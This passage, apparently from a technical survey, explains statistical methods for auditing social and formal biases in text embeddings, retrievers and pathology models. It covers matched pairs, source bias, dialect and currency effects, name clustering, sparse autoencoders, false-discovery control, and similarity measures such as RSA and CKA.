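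The choice can decide whether a finding is significant. Invented strings had a higher ratio of function-token to content-word changes than names did. The difference was significant when every test counted as independent, but not when the bootstrap drew whole swap pairs, of which there were only five. Wilson and Caliskan's chi-square tests have a similar weakness. Pairing each of their 20 teachers' résumés with 80 names makes 1,600 versions, and a search that selects 160 of them may pick the same few résumés and names repeatedly. An auditor has to add new names and résumés to make such a result more certain, because more combinations of the old ones add very little.

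## Preferences for length, position, source and language

The effect of invented names on ColBERT suggests that scores also depend on a text's form, including its length, sentence order, exact wording and language. Training rewards a model for encoding any such feature that happens to distinguish matching texts from others.

An auditor can isolate one feature at a time with matched pairs, meaning two documents that differ only in that feature. A name swap is one example. Subtracting the two scores for the same query cancels out whatever the documents share, such as their topic. A single difference could still be an accident of wording, so the auditor repeats the comparison for many queries and computes

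t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

where n is the number of queries. With 250 queries, a t above 1.97 or below −1.97 is significant. Since √250 is about 16, a t of 16 means that the average difference is about as large as the standard deviation of the differences. So t shows how consistent a preference is, but not how many places a document moves in the results.

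### Short documents, early answers and exact words

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built such pairs from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts such as "Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich". They turned each fact into a question ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?") and kept only facts stated in a single sentence of the article. They could then move that sentence or change the text around it. Each test used 250 questions and six dense retrievers.

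| Feature | Document with the higher score | Document with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | the answer sentence alone | the same sentence plus the rest of the article |
| Position | answer sentence first | answer sentence last |
| Literal match | the name as written in the question | another version of the same name |
| Repetition | answer plus two sentences naming the subject | answer plus two sentences not naming it |

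Both documents in every pair contained the answer. The preferences for short documents, early answers and literal matches were the strongest. For literal matches, the t-statistic was between 13 and 17 for all six models when the question used the short form of a name and the lower-scoring document used the long form.

Some of these preferences are defensible, since a searcher may be glad of a one-sentence answer and many articles put the most important information first. They do harm when they affect the ranking more than whether a document contains the answer. To test this, Fayyaz and colleagues wrote a short document that gives the subject's name twice and then adds a sentence about the subject without the answer. The competing document contained the answer between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences. Guessing would pick the document with the answer half the time. The six retrievers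 picked it in 0.4% to 2.4% of cases, ColBERT in 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model, in 8.0%.

Few real documents bury an answer in eight sentences about something else, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary search fails. The researchers also examined 60 real retrieval failures, a small sample but a better guide. Of these, 33 involved a long document, 11 a literal mismatch and only two the position of the answer. Length therefore seems to matter much more in practice than position, at least for text like Wikipedia's.

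Fayyaz and colleagues think short documents do well because unrelated sentences dilute the answer when a model compresses a text into one vector. ColBERT keeps a vector for every token and still failed the hardest test, so dilution is probably not the whole explanation.

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran tested for position preferences without using queries. They inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed sentences, then compared the new embedding with the original. Changes at the start lowered the cosine similarity by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. The preference for early text appeared with every method of encoding word order they tried, which suggests that it comes from training. Fayyaz and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a 2024 study by Coelho and colleagues, which found that the preference arises when models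 learn from matched pairs and grows with further training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages labeled as relevant.

Someone could exploit these preferences to spread false information. When the researchers added a wrong answer to the short document, five of the six retrievers scored that document higher than the correct one in every pair. GPT-4o models given the document with the wrong answer did 34% worse than with no document.

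### Negation

A short word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and barely change its vector. Suppose a model averages token vectors of length 1, and the average of the nine tokens in a sentence has length 0.5. Their sum then has length 4.5. If adding "not" contributes a tenth vector at right angles to that sum, the cosine between the old and new sentences is

4.5 / √(4.5² + 1²) = 0.98

A contextual model can do better, because "not" may also change the vectors of the words around it. But training has to reward this, and it won't if the non-matching training texts rarely differ from the matching ones by a negation.

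*Text Embeddings Should Capture Implicit Semantics, Not Just Surface Meaning* (2025) tested leading models on implied meaning, such as what a speaker hints at or which side they take. The models did only marginally better than a baseline that ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "it lowers blood pressure, not weight" from "it lowers weight, not blood pressure". This result is indirect evidence that embeddings depend heavily on which words a text contains. But implied meaning is harder than an explicit "not", so a model could fail these tasks and still handle negation.

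An auditor can test negation with a query like "drugs that do not raise blood pressure" and two documents that differ only in the word "not". Adding a neutral word such as "also" to the same sentence shows how much an extra word alone changes the score. If "not" changes the score no more than "also" does, the negation itself is not affecting the retriever's score.

### Machine-written text

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that retrievers rank passages written by language models above human passages with the same meaning, and called this source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite the passages in two datasets, then mixed the originals with the rewrites. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result and also tested models at earlier stages of training. They measured the preference by

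relative difference = 100 × (H − M) / [(H + M) / 2]

where H and M are the retrieval scores for human and machine passages. (The paper's printed formula divides by the sum instead of the average, but its figures match this version.) Negative values favor machine text. The table counts only the top result for each query.

| Retriever | Training on MS MARCO | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | yes | −47.0 | −26.9 |
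| TAS-B | yes | −45.3 | −7.1 |
| Contriever | no | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| Contriever | yes | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| E5 | no | −117.2 | +51.0 |
| E5 | yes | −37.7 | −17.2 |

ANCE's top result on SciFact was a relevant human-written passage for 15.3% of queries and a relevant machine-written one for 24.7%. Contriever ranked human-written text higher until it was trained on MS MARCO. The first studies tested only fully trained retrievers, so they could not have detected this change.

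Xion and Nejdl say that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, but in their own results on SciFact, it reduced E5's extreme preference for machine text. Their training also damaged E5 on NQ320K, where the human score fell from 33.2 to 11.2 and the machine score from 19.7 to 13.3. The officially released version of E5, which was also trained on MS MARCO, did not have this problem and still favored machine text on both datasets.

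Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a larger study of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They gave each of the top five results a weight that falls with rank, then subtracted the machine passages' share of the total weight from the human passages' share. The result runs from −1 (all machine) to 1 (all human), and is 0.28 if human passages are first, third and fifth.

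The five retrievers trained mainly on labeled relevant passages favored machine-generated text in all 70 combinations of model and dataset, and the preference was significant in 61. The preference varied among general-purpose embedding models. GTE favored machine-generated text on 13 datasets, while BCE favored human-written text on 12. SimCSE, an unsupervised model, favored human-written text on 13.

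Huang and colleagues then trained three unsupervised models on MS MARCO. In 34 of 42 cases, training shifted the model's preference towards machine text. In the other eight, the model already favored machine text, and training weakened that preference. Training on MS MARCO therefore seems to give different models a similar mild preference for machine text, which also fits E5's odd result on SciFact.

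It is less clear why retrievers can prefer machine-written text. Dai and colleagues suggested that it happens because retrievers and language models are built alike, but this can't explain why the same model's preference changes after more training. Wang and colleagues proposed that retrievers favor text with low perplexity, which means a language model can easily predict its words. Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity. Huang and colleagues found that the passages labeled as relevant in MS MARCO usually do too, so a retriever could learn to treat predictable text as a sign of relevance.

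However, across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and retrieval score was at most 0.033 in size, or about 0.1% of the variation. It is statistically significant only because there were so many pairs. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own encoders and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as chance. Perplexity alone is a poor explanation. The broader explanation looks better, because Huang and colleagues also found that the average difference between the vectors of relevant and irrelevant passages points in a similar direction to the difference between machine and human passages. Removing the part of each embedding along this direction reduced the preference, as did balancing the training examples.

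Length is not the main cause either. The machine passages were often shorter, but retrievers trained on relevance labels still preferred them after Huang and colleagues lengthened them. Clarity is harder to rule out, and if some rewrites were clearer, ranking them higher would be partly justified. The preference may not hold for other kinds of search. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports mixed preferences in systems that rank documents by shared words.

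### Tissue images that carry a hospital's signature

Medical image models have a similar problem. Pathologists stain and scan thin slices of tissue, and the stains and scanners differ between hospitals. Pathology models turn small tiles of these scans into embeddings, which should reflect the disease but also reflect the hospital. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer cases, a classifier trained on the embeddings may learn to recognize that hospital's stain instead of the cancer.

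de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a robustness index to compare such models. It takes the 50 nearest neighbors of every tile and computes

R = neighbors with the same cancer type / neighbors from the same medical center

They tested ten models on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five centers. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of Phikon, the model it was meant to improve on.

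The index is hard to interpret. Given the mix of tiles in this dataset, a random neighbor has a 21% chance of sharing the cancer type and also a 21% chance of sharing the center, so a model with random vectors would score about 1. A perfect model that grouped tiles by cancer type and ignored the center would score about 4, because some neighbors would come from the same center by chance. (The paper says its score would be infinite.)

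The errors are clearer evidence. When a simple classifier assigned a tile to the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues looked at the neighbors that led to the error. If the center made no difference, about 20% of these neighbors should have come from the tile's own center. Among the closest of them in Phikon-v2, over 95% did.

PathoROB, a later benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, uses a better index. It ignores neighbors that share both the tissue type and the hospital, or neither, because they don't show which of the two brought them close. The new index is

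RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbors with the same biology from other hospitals, and OS counts neighbors with different biology from the same hospital. If tumor tiles from one hospital have 200 tumor neighbors from other hospitals and 100 healthy neighbors from their own, the index is 0.67.

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) calculates this index for 20 pathology models. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles, it ranged from 0.009 for Phikon to 0.842 for GenBio-PathFM. DINOv2-B, trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.561, higher than 12 of the pathology models, although it was the worst at telling tumors from normal tissue. Every pathology model's embeddings predicted the hospital with at least 91% accuracy, so a probe would find leakage in all of them. The index shows whether the hospital or the disease has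 more influence on which tiles lie close together.

The index leaves out any tile that has no SO or OS neighbors nearby. On Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of tiles counted, depending on the model, so the scores of different models describe different tiles. Grisi and colleagues' alternative, CRoMa, searches further out for the five nearest neighbors of each kind. If their average distances are d(SO) and d(OS), a tile's score is

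CRoMa = [d(OS) − d(SO)] / [d(OS) + d(SO)]

Negative scores mean that the hospital outweighs the biology. Virchow2's median score was 0.20, which corresponds to OS neighbors 1.5 times as far away as SO neighbors, but 12.9% of its tiles scored zero or below, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L. CRoMa ranks the models almost exactly as the older index does, so its main benefit is showing which tiles are at risk.

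The researchers also trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis increasingly coincided. Models with a higher CRoMa lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The correlations were lower, between 0.64 and 0.85, at hospitals absent from the training data.

Retraining can reduce the problem. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) used it to raise the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Before retraining, Phikon-v2's tiles clustered by hospital and not at all by whether they contained cancer. Three of the five hospitals used the same scanner, and their tiles formed a single cluster, so much of the apparent hospital effect probably came from the equipment. After retraining, the tiles clustered by cancer and hardly at all by hospital, even though none of the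 five hospitals had supplied data for the retraining. The researchers work at Waiv, a company that released two of the retrained models, but the models also did better overall on three other benchmarks. Phikon's index on Camelyon was still only 0.244 after retraining.

### Languages, dialects and currencies

An auditor could use the same index for a multilingual model by replacing biology with meaning and hospital with language. The model groups texts by language if a French article about taxes lies closer to a French article about football than to an English article about taxes. This could easily happen when most training pairs have both texts in the same language, because encoding the language then helps the model reject texts in other languages.

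A high similarity between translations does not rule out grouping by language, since unrelated texts in the same language might be even more similar. Nor does it guarantee equal ranking. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared texts in standard American English with versions in other dialects and with translations into six languages, from French to Yoruba. A 300-million-parameter embedding model gave matched dialect pairs high similarity scores. The study takes this as evidence that dialect biases in language models are a reaction to form and not to a difference in meaning. That is reasonable, but a search engine could still rank one dialect lower. If two versions have vectors u and v of length 1, their scores for a query of length 1 can differ by as much as

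√(2 − 2 cos(u, v))

For a cosine of 0.95, the maximum difference is 0.32. Most queries would produce a much smaller one, but finding out how much smaller requires a test with real queries.

Currencies are another case where form and social group overlap. *Uncovering Currency Bias and Syntax Gap in Text Embedding Models* (Sudevan, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by varying how a text referred to a currency (by name, symbol or abbreviation) and by replacing one currency with another. The models often failed to place different forms of the same currency together, and they linked several currencies disproportionately to risk or poverty. Replacing the currency also changed sentiment analysis results and some predictions of whether a borrower would default.

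Swapping currencies is harder than swapping names. If an auditor changes "10,000 dollars" to "10,000 naira", the loan becomes far smaller, and a credit model's output should change. Converting the amount preserves its value but changes the number, so the pair differs in two ways. The failure to match currency symbols with currency names is also partly excusable, because "$" is the symbol for several countries' currencies.

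The currencies of the poorest countries may be most at risk, since *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that large language models did worse with them than with the currencies of the richest countries. One reason may be that they are rare in the training text. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (2022) notes that earlier studies had linked word frequency to distorted embeddings and to representational harm. Embedding models may not follow the same pattern as text generators, so an auditor should still test each currency separately.

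A preference for form becomes a social bias when the form is more common in one group's texts and ranking other texts lower is unwanted for the stated use. Ranking English pages first is fine for someone who reads only English. But it is a social bias if a search for the best candidates ranks an equally qualified applicant lower for writing in Spanish, or if a literature search ranks relevant studies lower because they come from one country.

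The social effect of these preferences can be less obvious. Fayyaz and colleagues' test includes an Iranian architect whose name different texts write as "Seyhun" or "Houshang Seyhoun". A preference for literal matches makes people like him harder to find, because names from other alphabets often have several spellings in English. A preference for short texts could rank texts lower if they are in languages that a model splits into more tokens. Even the hospital signature could become a social bias if the hospitals with unusual scanners mostly treat poorer patients, who would then get less reliable diagnoses.

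## Finding biases that nobody listed in advance

To run the tests described so far, an auditor must first decide what to look for. WEAT needs word lists for two groups, a probe needs records of each person's gender, and matched pairs need a feature to vary. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an expert in the United States who may not think to test for caste discrimination, and so could miss an embedding's associations with certain Indian surnames.

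Testing everything can produce many false positives. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, imagines a researcher who checks 32,000 features of a language model for a link with positive or negative sentiment. Even if none of them had a link, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 1,600. A discovery method therefore has to propose candidates, rank them in a way that allows for chance, and check the best ones on data not used in the search. Without that last check, the top candidates will usually look stronger than they are, because some of them ranked highly by chance.

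### Clustering names and words

Swinger and colleagues built such a method for word vectors. They start with first names given to at least 1,000 people between 1938 and 2017, according to US Social Security records. A classifier that separates names from other words removes the 20% that look least like names, such as "May" and "Virginia". K-means clustering, which divides vectors into a chosen number of groups around their averages, then sorts the remaining names into 12 groups without any information about gender or race. It also sorts 30,000 common lower-case words into 64 categories, many of which are topics such as food, jobs or crime.

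Within each category, the algorithm assigns every word to the nearest group of names. For each group it then picks the three assigned words with the highest values of

(X̄ᵢ − μ) · (w − Āⱼ)

Here X̄ᵢ is the average vector of the names in group i, μ is the average over all the groups, w is the word's vector and Āⱼ is the average vector of its category. Subtracting the averages leaves what is distinctive about the names and the word. "Tortillas" scores high for a group only if it lies closer to those names than other food words do.

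The three best words out of dozens will score fairly high even if names and words are unrelated. To allow for this, the researchers rotate all the name vectors together in a random direction, which preserves the distances between names but destroys any relation to the words. They then rerun the algorithm to select the best words for the rotated vectors. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the p-value is roughly the share of rotations that score at least as high as the real vectors.

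With 12 groups and 64 categories there are 768 pairings, of which about 38 would pass at the 5% level by chance. Swinger and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results it accepts. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

and accepts the first k results. Suppose five tests give 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three. The fourth would have passed an ordinary test. The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain benign ways. Here the groups compete for the same words, so 5% is probably only approximate.

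### What the clusters revealed

The table shows some of the pairings in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The researchers afterwards used public records to work out who was in each group.

| Typical names | Group | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Janice, Jeanette, Lenna | 98% female, average birth year 1968 | registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman |
| Keith, Gabe, Alfred | 96% male, 86% White | pitchman, retired, pundit |
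| Dashaun, Jamell, Marlon | 95% male, 32% Black | aggravated robbery, aggravated assault, felonious assault |
| Miguel, Deisy, Violeta | 70% Hispanic | illegal immigrant, drug trafficking, deported |
| Kamal, Nailah, Kya | 32% Asian | shopkeeper, villager, cricketer |
| Yael, Moses, Michal | mostly Israeli names | kosher, hummus, bagel |

Few auditors in the United States would have thought to include a group of Israeli names. The link between those names and "kosher" is harmless for most uses, but the algorithm does not distinguish it from the link between Hispanic names and drug trafficking. A person still has to judge which associations are unwanted for the stated use.

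The algorithm found 235 significant pairings in word2vec, 160 in fastText and 442 in GloVe. To see whether these matched stereotypes, Swinger and colleagues showed crowd workers the words from the 12 highest-ranked categories and asked which group of names people would stereotypically link with them. The workers' most common choice matched the algorithm's 72% of the time for word2vec, 80% for fastText and 48% for GloVe. The workers had about eight groups to choose from on average, so random guessing would match about one time in eight.

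GloVe produced the largest number of significant results but the lowest agreement, possibly because random rotation is an easy standard to beat. Names and ordinary words come from the same embedding, so they may share directions that have nothing to do with stereotypes, such as one that separates rare words from common ones. A rotation destroys that shared structure too, so a pairing can be significant just because rare names lie near rare words.

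The researchers also ran the algorithm on the word2vec vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. The two most male groups of names no longer had any significant associations, but "aggravated robbery" was still linked to a group that was 49% Black, with names such as Shaneka and Tavon.

The original word2vec vectors also contain indirect bias, such as the link between "receptionist" and "softball". Similarly, "volleyball" lies nearer to "hostess" than "cornerback" (a position in American football) does, and the reverse is true for "cab driver". Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 such combinations of significant word sets and found this kind of alignment in 99% of them. The percentage is high partly because the algorithm had chosen all of these words for their closeness to the same groups of names.

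The method can find only biases that show up in names. No cluster of first names represented Asian Americans, perhaps because many have first names that are common in other groups. When the researchers used surnames instead, a largely Asian cluster appeared, with names such as Yu and Nakamura. Disabled people have no distinctive first names or surnames, so neither list would reveal a bias against them.

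### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can propose a much wider range of candidates, including matters of style or format. It is a small network that rewrites a dense vector x as a longer list of numbers, a, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

a = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Da + c

The matrices E and D and the constants e and c are learned in training. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in "top-k" versions it also sets everything except the k largest values to zero. Each position in a is called a feature, and the matching column of D is the feature's direction in the original space. Training minimizes

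loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalizes the total size of the activations. Top-k versions can leave out the second term because they limit the number of active features directly.

The list can be longer than the original vector because few features are active at once. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding uses the directions (1, 0) for medicine, (−0.5, 0.87) for law and (−0.5, −0.87) for cooking. A text with the vector (0.5, 0.87) is one part medicine and one part law, so a = (1, 1, 0). If a text is equally about all three topics, they can't be recovered from its vector, because the three directions add up to (0, 0).

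The features have no labels at first. To label one, researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate it and some that don't, and ask what the first set has in common. They can check the label by having a model mark which new texts fit it and comparing those marks with the feature's activations.

The features reveal different things depending on which model's vectors the autoencoder was trained on. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained autoencoders on text embeddings of scientific papers, and *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) trained one on embeddings of multilingual text to isolate features that encode the language. Features like these describe what the embedding model represents, so an auditor can use them to look for biases in it. An auditor can also run texts through a separate "reader" language model and use an autoencoder trained on that model's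 internal vectors. Those features describe the texts, so they can reveal odd patterns in a model's training data or output, but not whether an embedding model has picked up those patterns.

An audit that uses a sparse autoencoder can still be limited to concepts chosen in advance. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on 37 novels by women, most of them from the nineteenth century, and then trained sparse autoencoders on its layers. They matched the autoencoders' features to 11 such concepts, including marriage and class. This can show how the model represents those concepts, but it would miss any others.

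### Searching a dataset for odd pairs

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the reader approach to search for unexpected correlations. Their reader was Llama 3.3 70B, with an autoencoder of 65,536 features from the company Goodfire. For each document, they recorded which features were active anywhere in the text. They then measured how often two features i and j occurred in the same documents, using normalized pointwise mutual information:

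NPMI = log[ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ] / −log P(i, j)

The NPMI is 0 if two features occur together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose each feature is active in 20 of 1,000 comments and both are active in 15. Only 0.4 joint comments would be expected by chance, so the NPMI is 0.86. If each were active in 500 comments and both in 375, the overlap would still be 75%, but 250 joint comments would be expected by chance, so the NPMI would be only 0.41. Very rare features are a problem because two features that each occur once, in the same comment, have an NPMI of 1. An auditor therefore also needs to set a minimum frequency.

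Most pairs with a high NPMI are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only pairs whose labels have a low similarity according to an ordinary embedding model. In one test, they required an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2. This filter could hide the biases an auditor wants to find. If the embedding model links an ethnic group with crime, it may give the two labels a high similarity, and the filter would discard the pair.

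To test the search, the researchers planted correlated pairs of features in a collection of 1,000 texts. Ten of the texts were machine-written, including Croatian texts full of emojis and explanations of baseball rules in slang. The search recovered the planted pairs. A language model that read the same texts and listed correlations found the pairs in some runs but not others, depending on the order of the texts. That model was mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model from 2025, so a current one might do better. The researchers knew which pairs to look for, and counted a "Slavic" or "Russian" feature as a match for Croatian. The test shows that the right pairs were on the list, but not that someone who didn't know them in advance would have noticed them.

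In 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset, features for offensive language often occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. When a language model checked the comments for these concepts directly, it confirmed most of the links. These links in the comments have more than one possible explanation. People may be insulting racial, gender or religious groups, or mentioning those groups when they complain about insults. In either case, an embedding model trained on such comments could learn to place words for the groups near offensive language, and an auditor could check for this with an association test.

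The dictionary of features may itself be incomplete. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and they suggest that Goodfire may have removed many harmful ones. If the missing 6% included slurs or hostile stereotypes, the dictionary would lack the items a bias audit most needs. Swinger and colleagues' method, by contrast, turned up several slurs, which they censored only when they printed the results. Goodfire's dictionary must have kept some features for offensive language, because the result for CivilComments would have been impossible without them.

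### Labels that are wrong and features that vanish

Jiang and colleagues found that some pairs co-occurred only because one or both features had a bad label and the two actually responded to the same thing. Automatic label scores are a weak safeguard against bad labels. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored features of two language models while changing details of the procedure. In the most stable scoring method, a model uses only the label to guess which texts activate the feature. Even with this method, when they drew new example texts, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in scores for one model and 7% for the other. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. The average score hardly changed, so a dictionary can look reliable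 overall even though the score for any one label, such as "offensive language", is weak evidence about that label.

A convincing label doesn't show that the autoencoder has learned much either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which key parts stayed at or near their random starting values. On a standard test of how well labels fit, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. The researchers also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common, while the top-k type recovered 43%. Biases against small minorities may depend on features that are rare in the data, which are the ones an autoencoder is most likely to miss.

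Features can also fail to respond where they should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". The autoencoder had a separate feature for "short", which had absorbed the information about the first letter. This happens because training rewards using few features, and one feature that encodes both facts can replace two whenever "short" appears. The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds that others had published.

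The same could happen with social groups. A comment about mothers is also about women, but a feature for mothers might absorb that information and leave the "women" feature inactive. An auditor who counted how often the "women" feature occurs with offensive language would then miss insults aimed at mothers. Larger dictionaries also tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones, and *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports this for text embeddings too. If "women" splits into women in politics, women in sport and so on, each feature may be too rare to pass the minimum frequency.

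The list of features even depends on the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, where a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. These autoencoders had only 16,384 features each, which may explain some of the difference. The features that almost never reappeared were active less often, and many responded to spelling or punctuation instead of meaning.

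An auditor can train several autoencoders and keep only the candidate biases that recur across them. This removes many candidates that arise by chance in a single training run, but it may also remove real biases that depend on spelling, such as a retriever's reaction to an unusual name.

### From a candidate to a finding

Jiang and colleagues' search covers up to 1.9 billion pairs of features, and a threshold for NPMI does not control how many of the pairs above it are there by chance. Enkhbayar suggests a way to control false discoveries when there is an outcome to predict. The method gives each feature a "knockoff", an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. A regression then uses the features and their copies together, and each feature gets the score

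W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|

If a feature has no real link, its score is as likely to be negative (its copy did better) as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. Enkhbayar tested 512 features of a small language model on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. With a limit of 10% on false discoveries, the method accepted 129 features with scores of at least 0.158. With 129 features accepted, that limit allows at most 11 features to score −0.158 or below.

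Failing the test does not establish that a feature is noise or a spurious correlation, although Enkhbayar concludes this about the other 75% of the features. Two features that carry the same information can share the weight between them so that neither passes. The 10% limit is also approximate, because the copies are generated as if activations followed a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for values that are often zero and never negative. An audit of a retriever could use the similarity score as the outcome and treat the accepted features as candidates for semantic or social biases.

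A simpler option is to split the texts in half. The auditor searches one half, writes down the 50 most worrying candidates and tests only those on the other half. The correction then covers 50 tests instead of 1.9 billion. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also combines a large-scale search with large-scale testing, and does not first filter features by how well they predict the outcome. Filtering and testing on the same data would make the p-values too small.

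New data can also show whether a pattern in a dataset affects a model. In the training data of the language model Tulu 3, Jiang and colleagues found that features for math and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a "hope" feature in the answers, because many math solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". They then tested the model on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the sentence, even in answers to some programming questions that had several parts and mentioned a character.

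In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unknown concepts. They point out that the best-known negative results involve concepts chosen in advance. In one study with 113 classification tasks, classifiers using an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers using the language model's own vectors. This is unsurprising, because the features are computed from those vectors and can't contain more information. The successes they describe are searches without a preset target, such as finding which concepts predict clicks on news headlines. Movva led the headline study, so the evidence is not entirely independent, but the distinction between discovering unknown concepts and detecting known ones makes sense for audits. Once a search finds a possible bias, an auditor can test for it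 with a probe, a counterfactual swap or matched pairs, which don't depend on the quality of the autoencoder's features.

This also makes wrong labels and unstable features less serious, because a false candidate takes up some of the auditor's time and then fails the next test. Missed biases are worse, since nothing draws attention to them. Swinger and colleagues suggest that finding little or no bias can be a "green light" for using an embedding. That is too generous even for their own method, which would have found little or no bias concerning Asian Americans if they had tried only first names.

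## Comparing what two embedding models represent

Comparing two embedding models gives an auditor another way to find biases that nobody listed in advance. The auditor embeds the same items with both models and looks for groups of items that only one model places close together. The comparison also helps a company see what will change when it replaces its embedding model. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to these changes because two models can be equally accurate and still group the same items by different traits.

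### From coordinates to kernel matrices

Subtracting one model's vector for a text from the other model's vector doesn't work, even if both have the same number of coordinates. Training doesn't give the coordinates fixed meanings, so the fifth number in one model has no counterpart in the other. Suppose one model gives three texts the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and another model turns the whole space by 90 degrees, which gives (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Every coordinate is different, but the cosine similarities between the texts are the same in both models:

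| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Text 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Text 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

This table is a kernel matrix. It has one row and one column per item, however long the vectors are, so an auditor can compare a model that uses 768 numbers per text with one that uses 3,072. The entries can also be dot products or values of the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), which is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones.

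Methods for comparing what two models represent came to machine learning from neuroscience, where researchers compare brain recordings with computer models that have no units in common with them. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) explains that these methods describe each item by its relations to the other items, not by the dimensions that encode it.

### Three ways to score similarity

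Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, starts with the distance between every pair of items in each model. It then correlates the two lists of distances:

RSA = Spearman correlation of D_A(i, j) with D_B(i, j) over all pairs i < j

With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances, so RSA is 1 if both models rank the pairs in the same order from closest to furthest. The auditor has to choose a distance measure, such as one minus the cosine.

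Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. In the common linear version, the auditor subtracts each model's average embedding from all its vectors, fills the kernel matrices with dot products and computes

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √[ Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)² ]

where each sum covers all i and j. This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It runs from 0 to 1, and it doesn't change if a model rotates its space or multiplies all its vectors by the same number.

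Nearest-neighbor overlap ignores everything except the closest items. If N_A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in model A, then

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If the two models share seven of an item's ten nearest neighbors, that item contributes 0.7. This score is the closest of the three to what search engine users would notice, because they see only the top results.

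The scores can give conflicting results for the same two models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that stretching all of a model's distances nonlinearly, without changing their order, leaves every item's neighbors the same but can lower CKA.

### A score of 0.995 that hides the group

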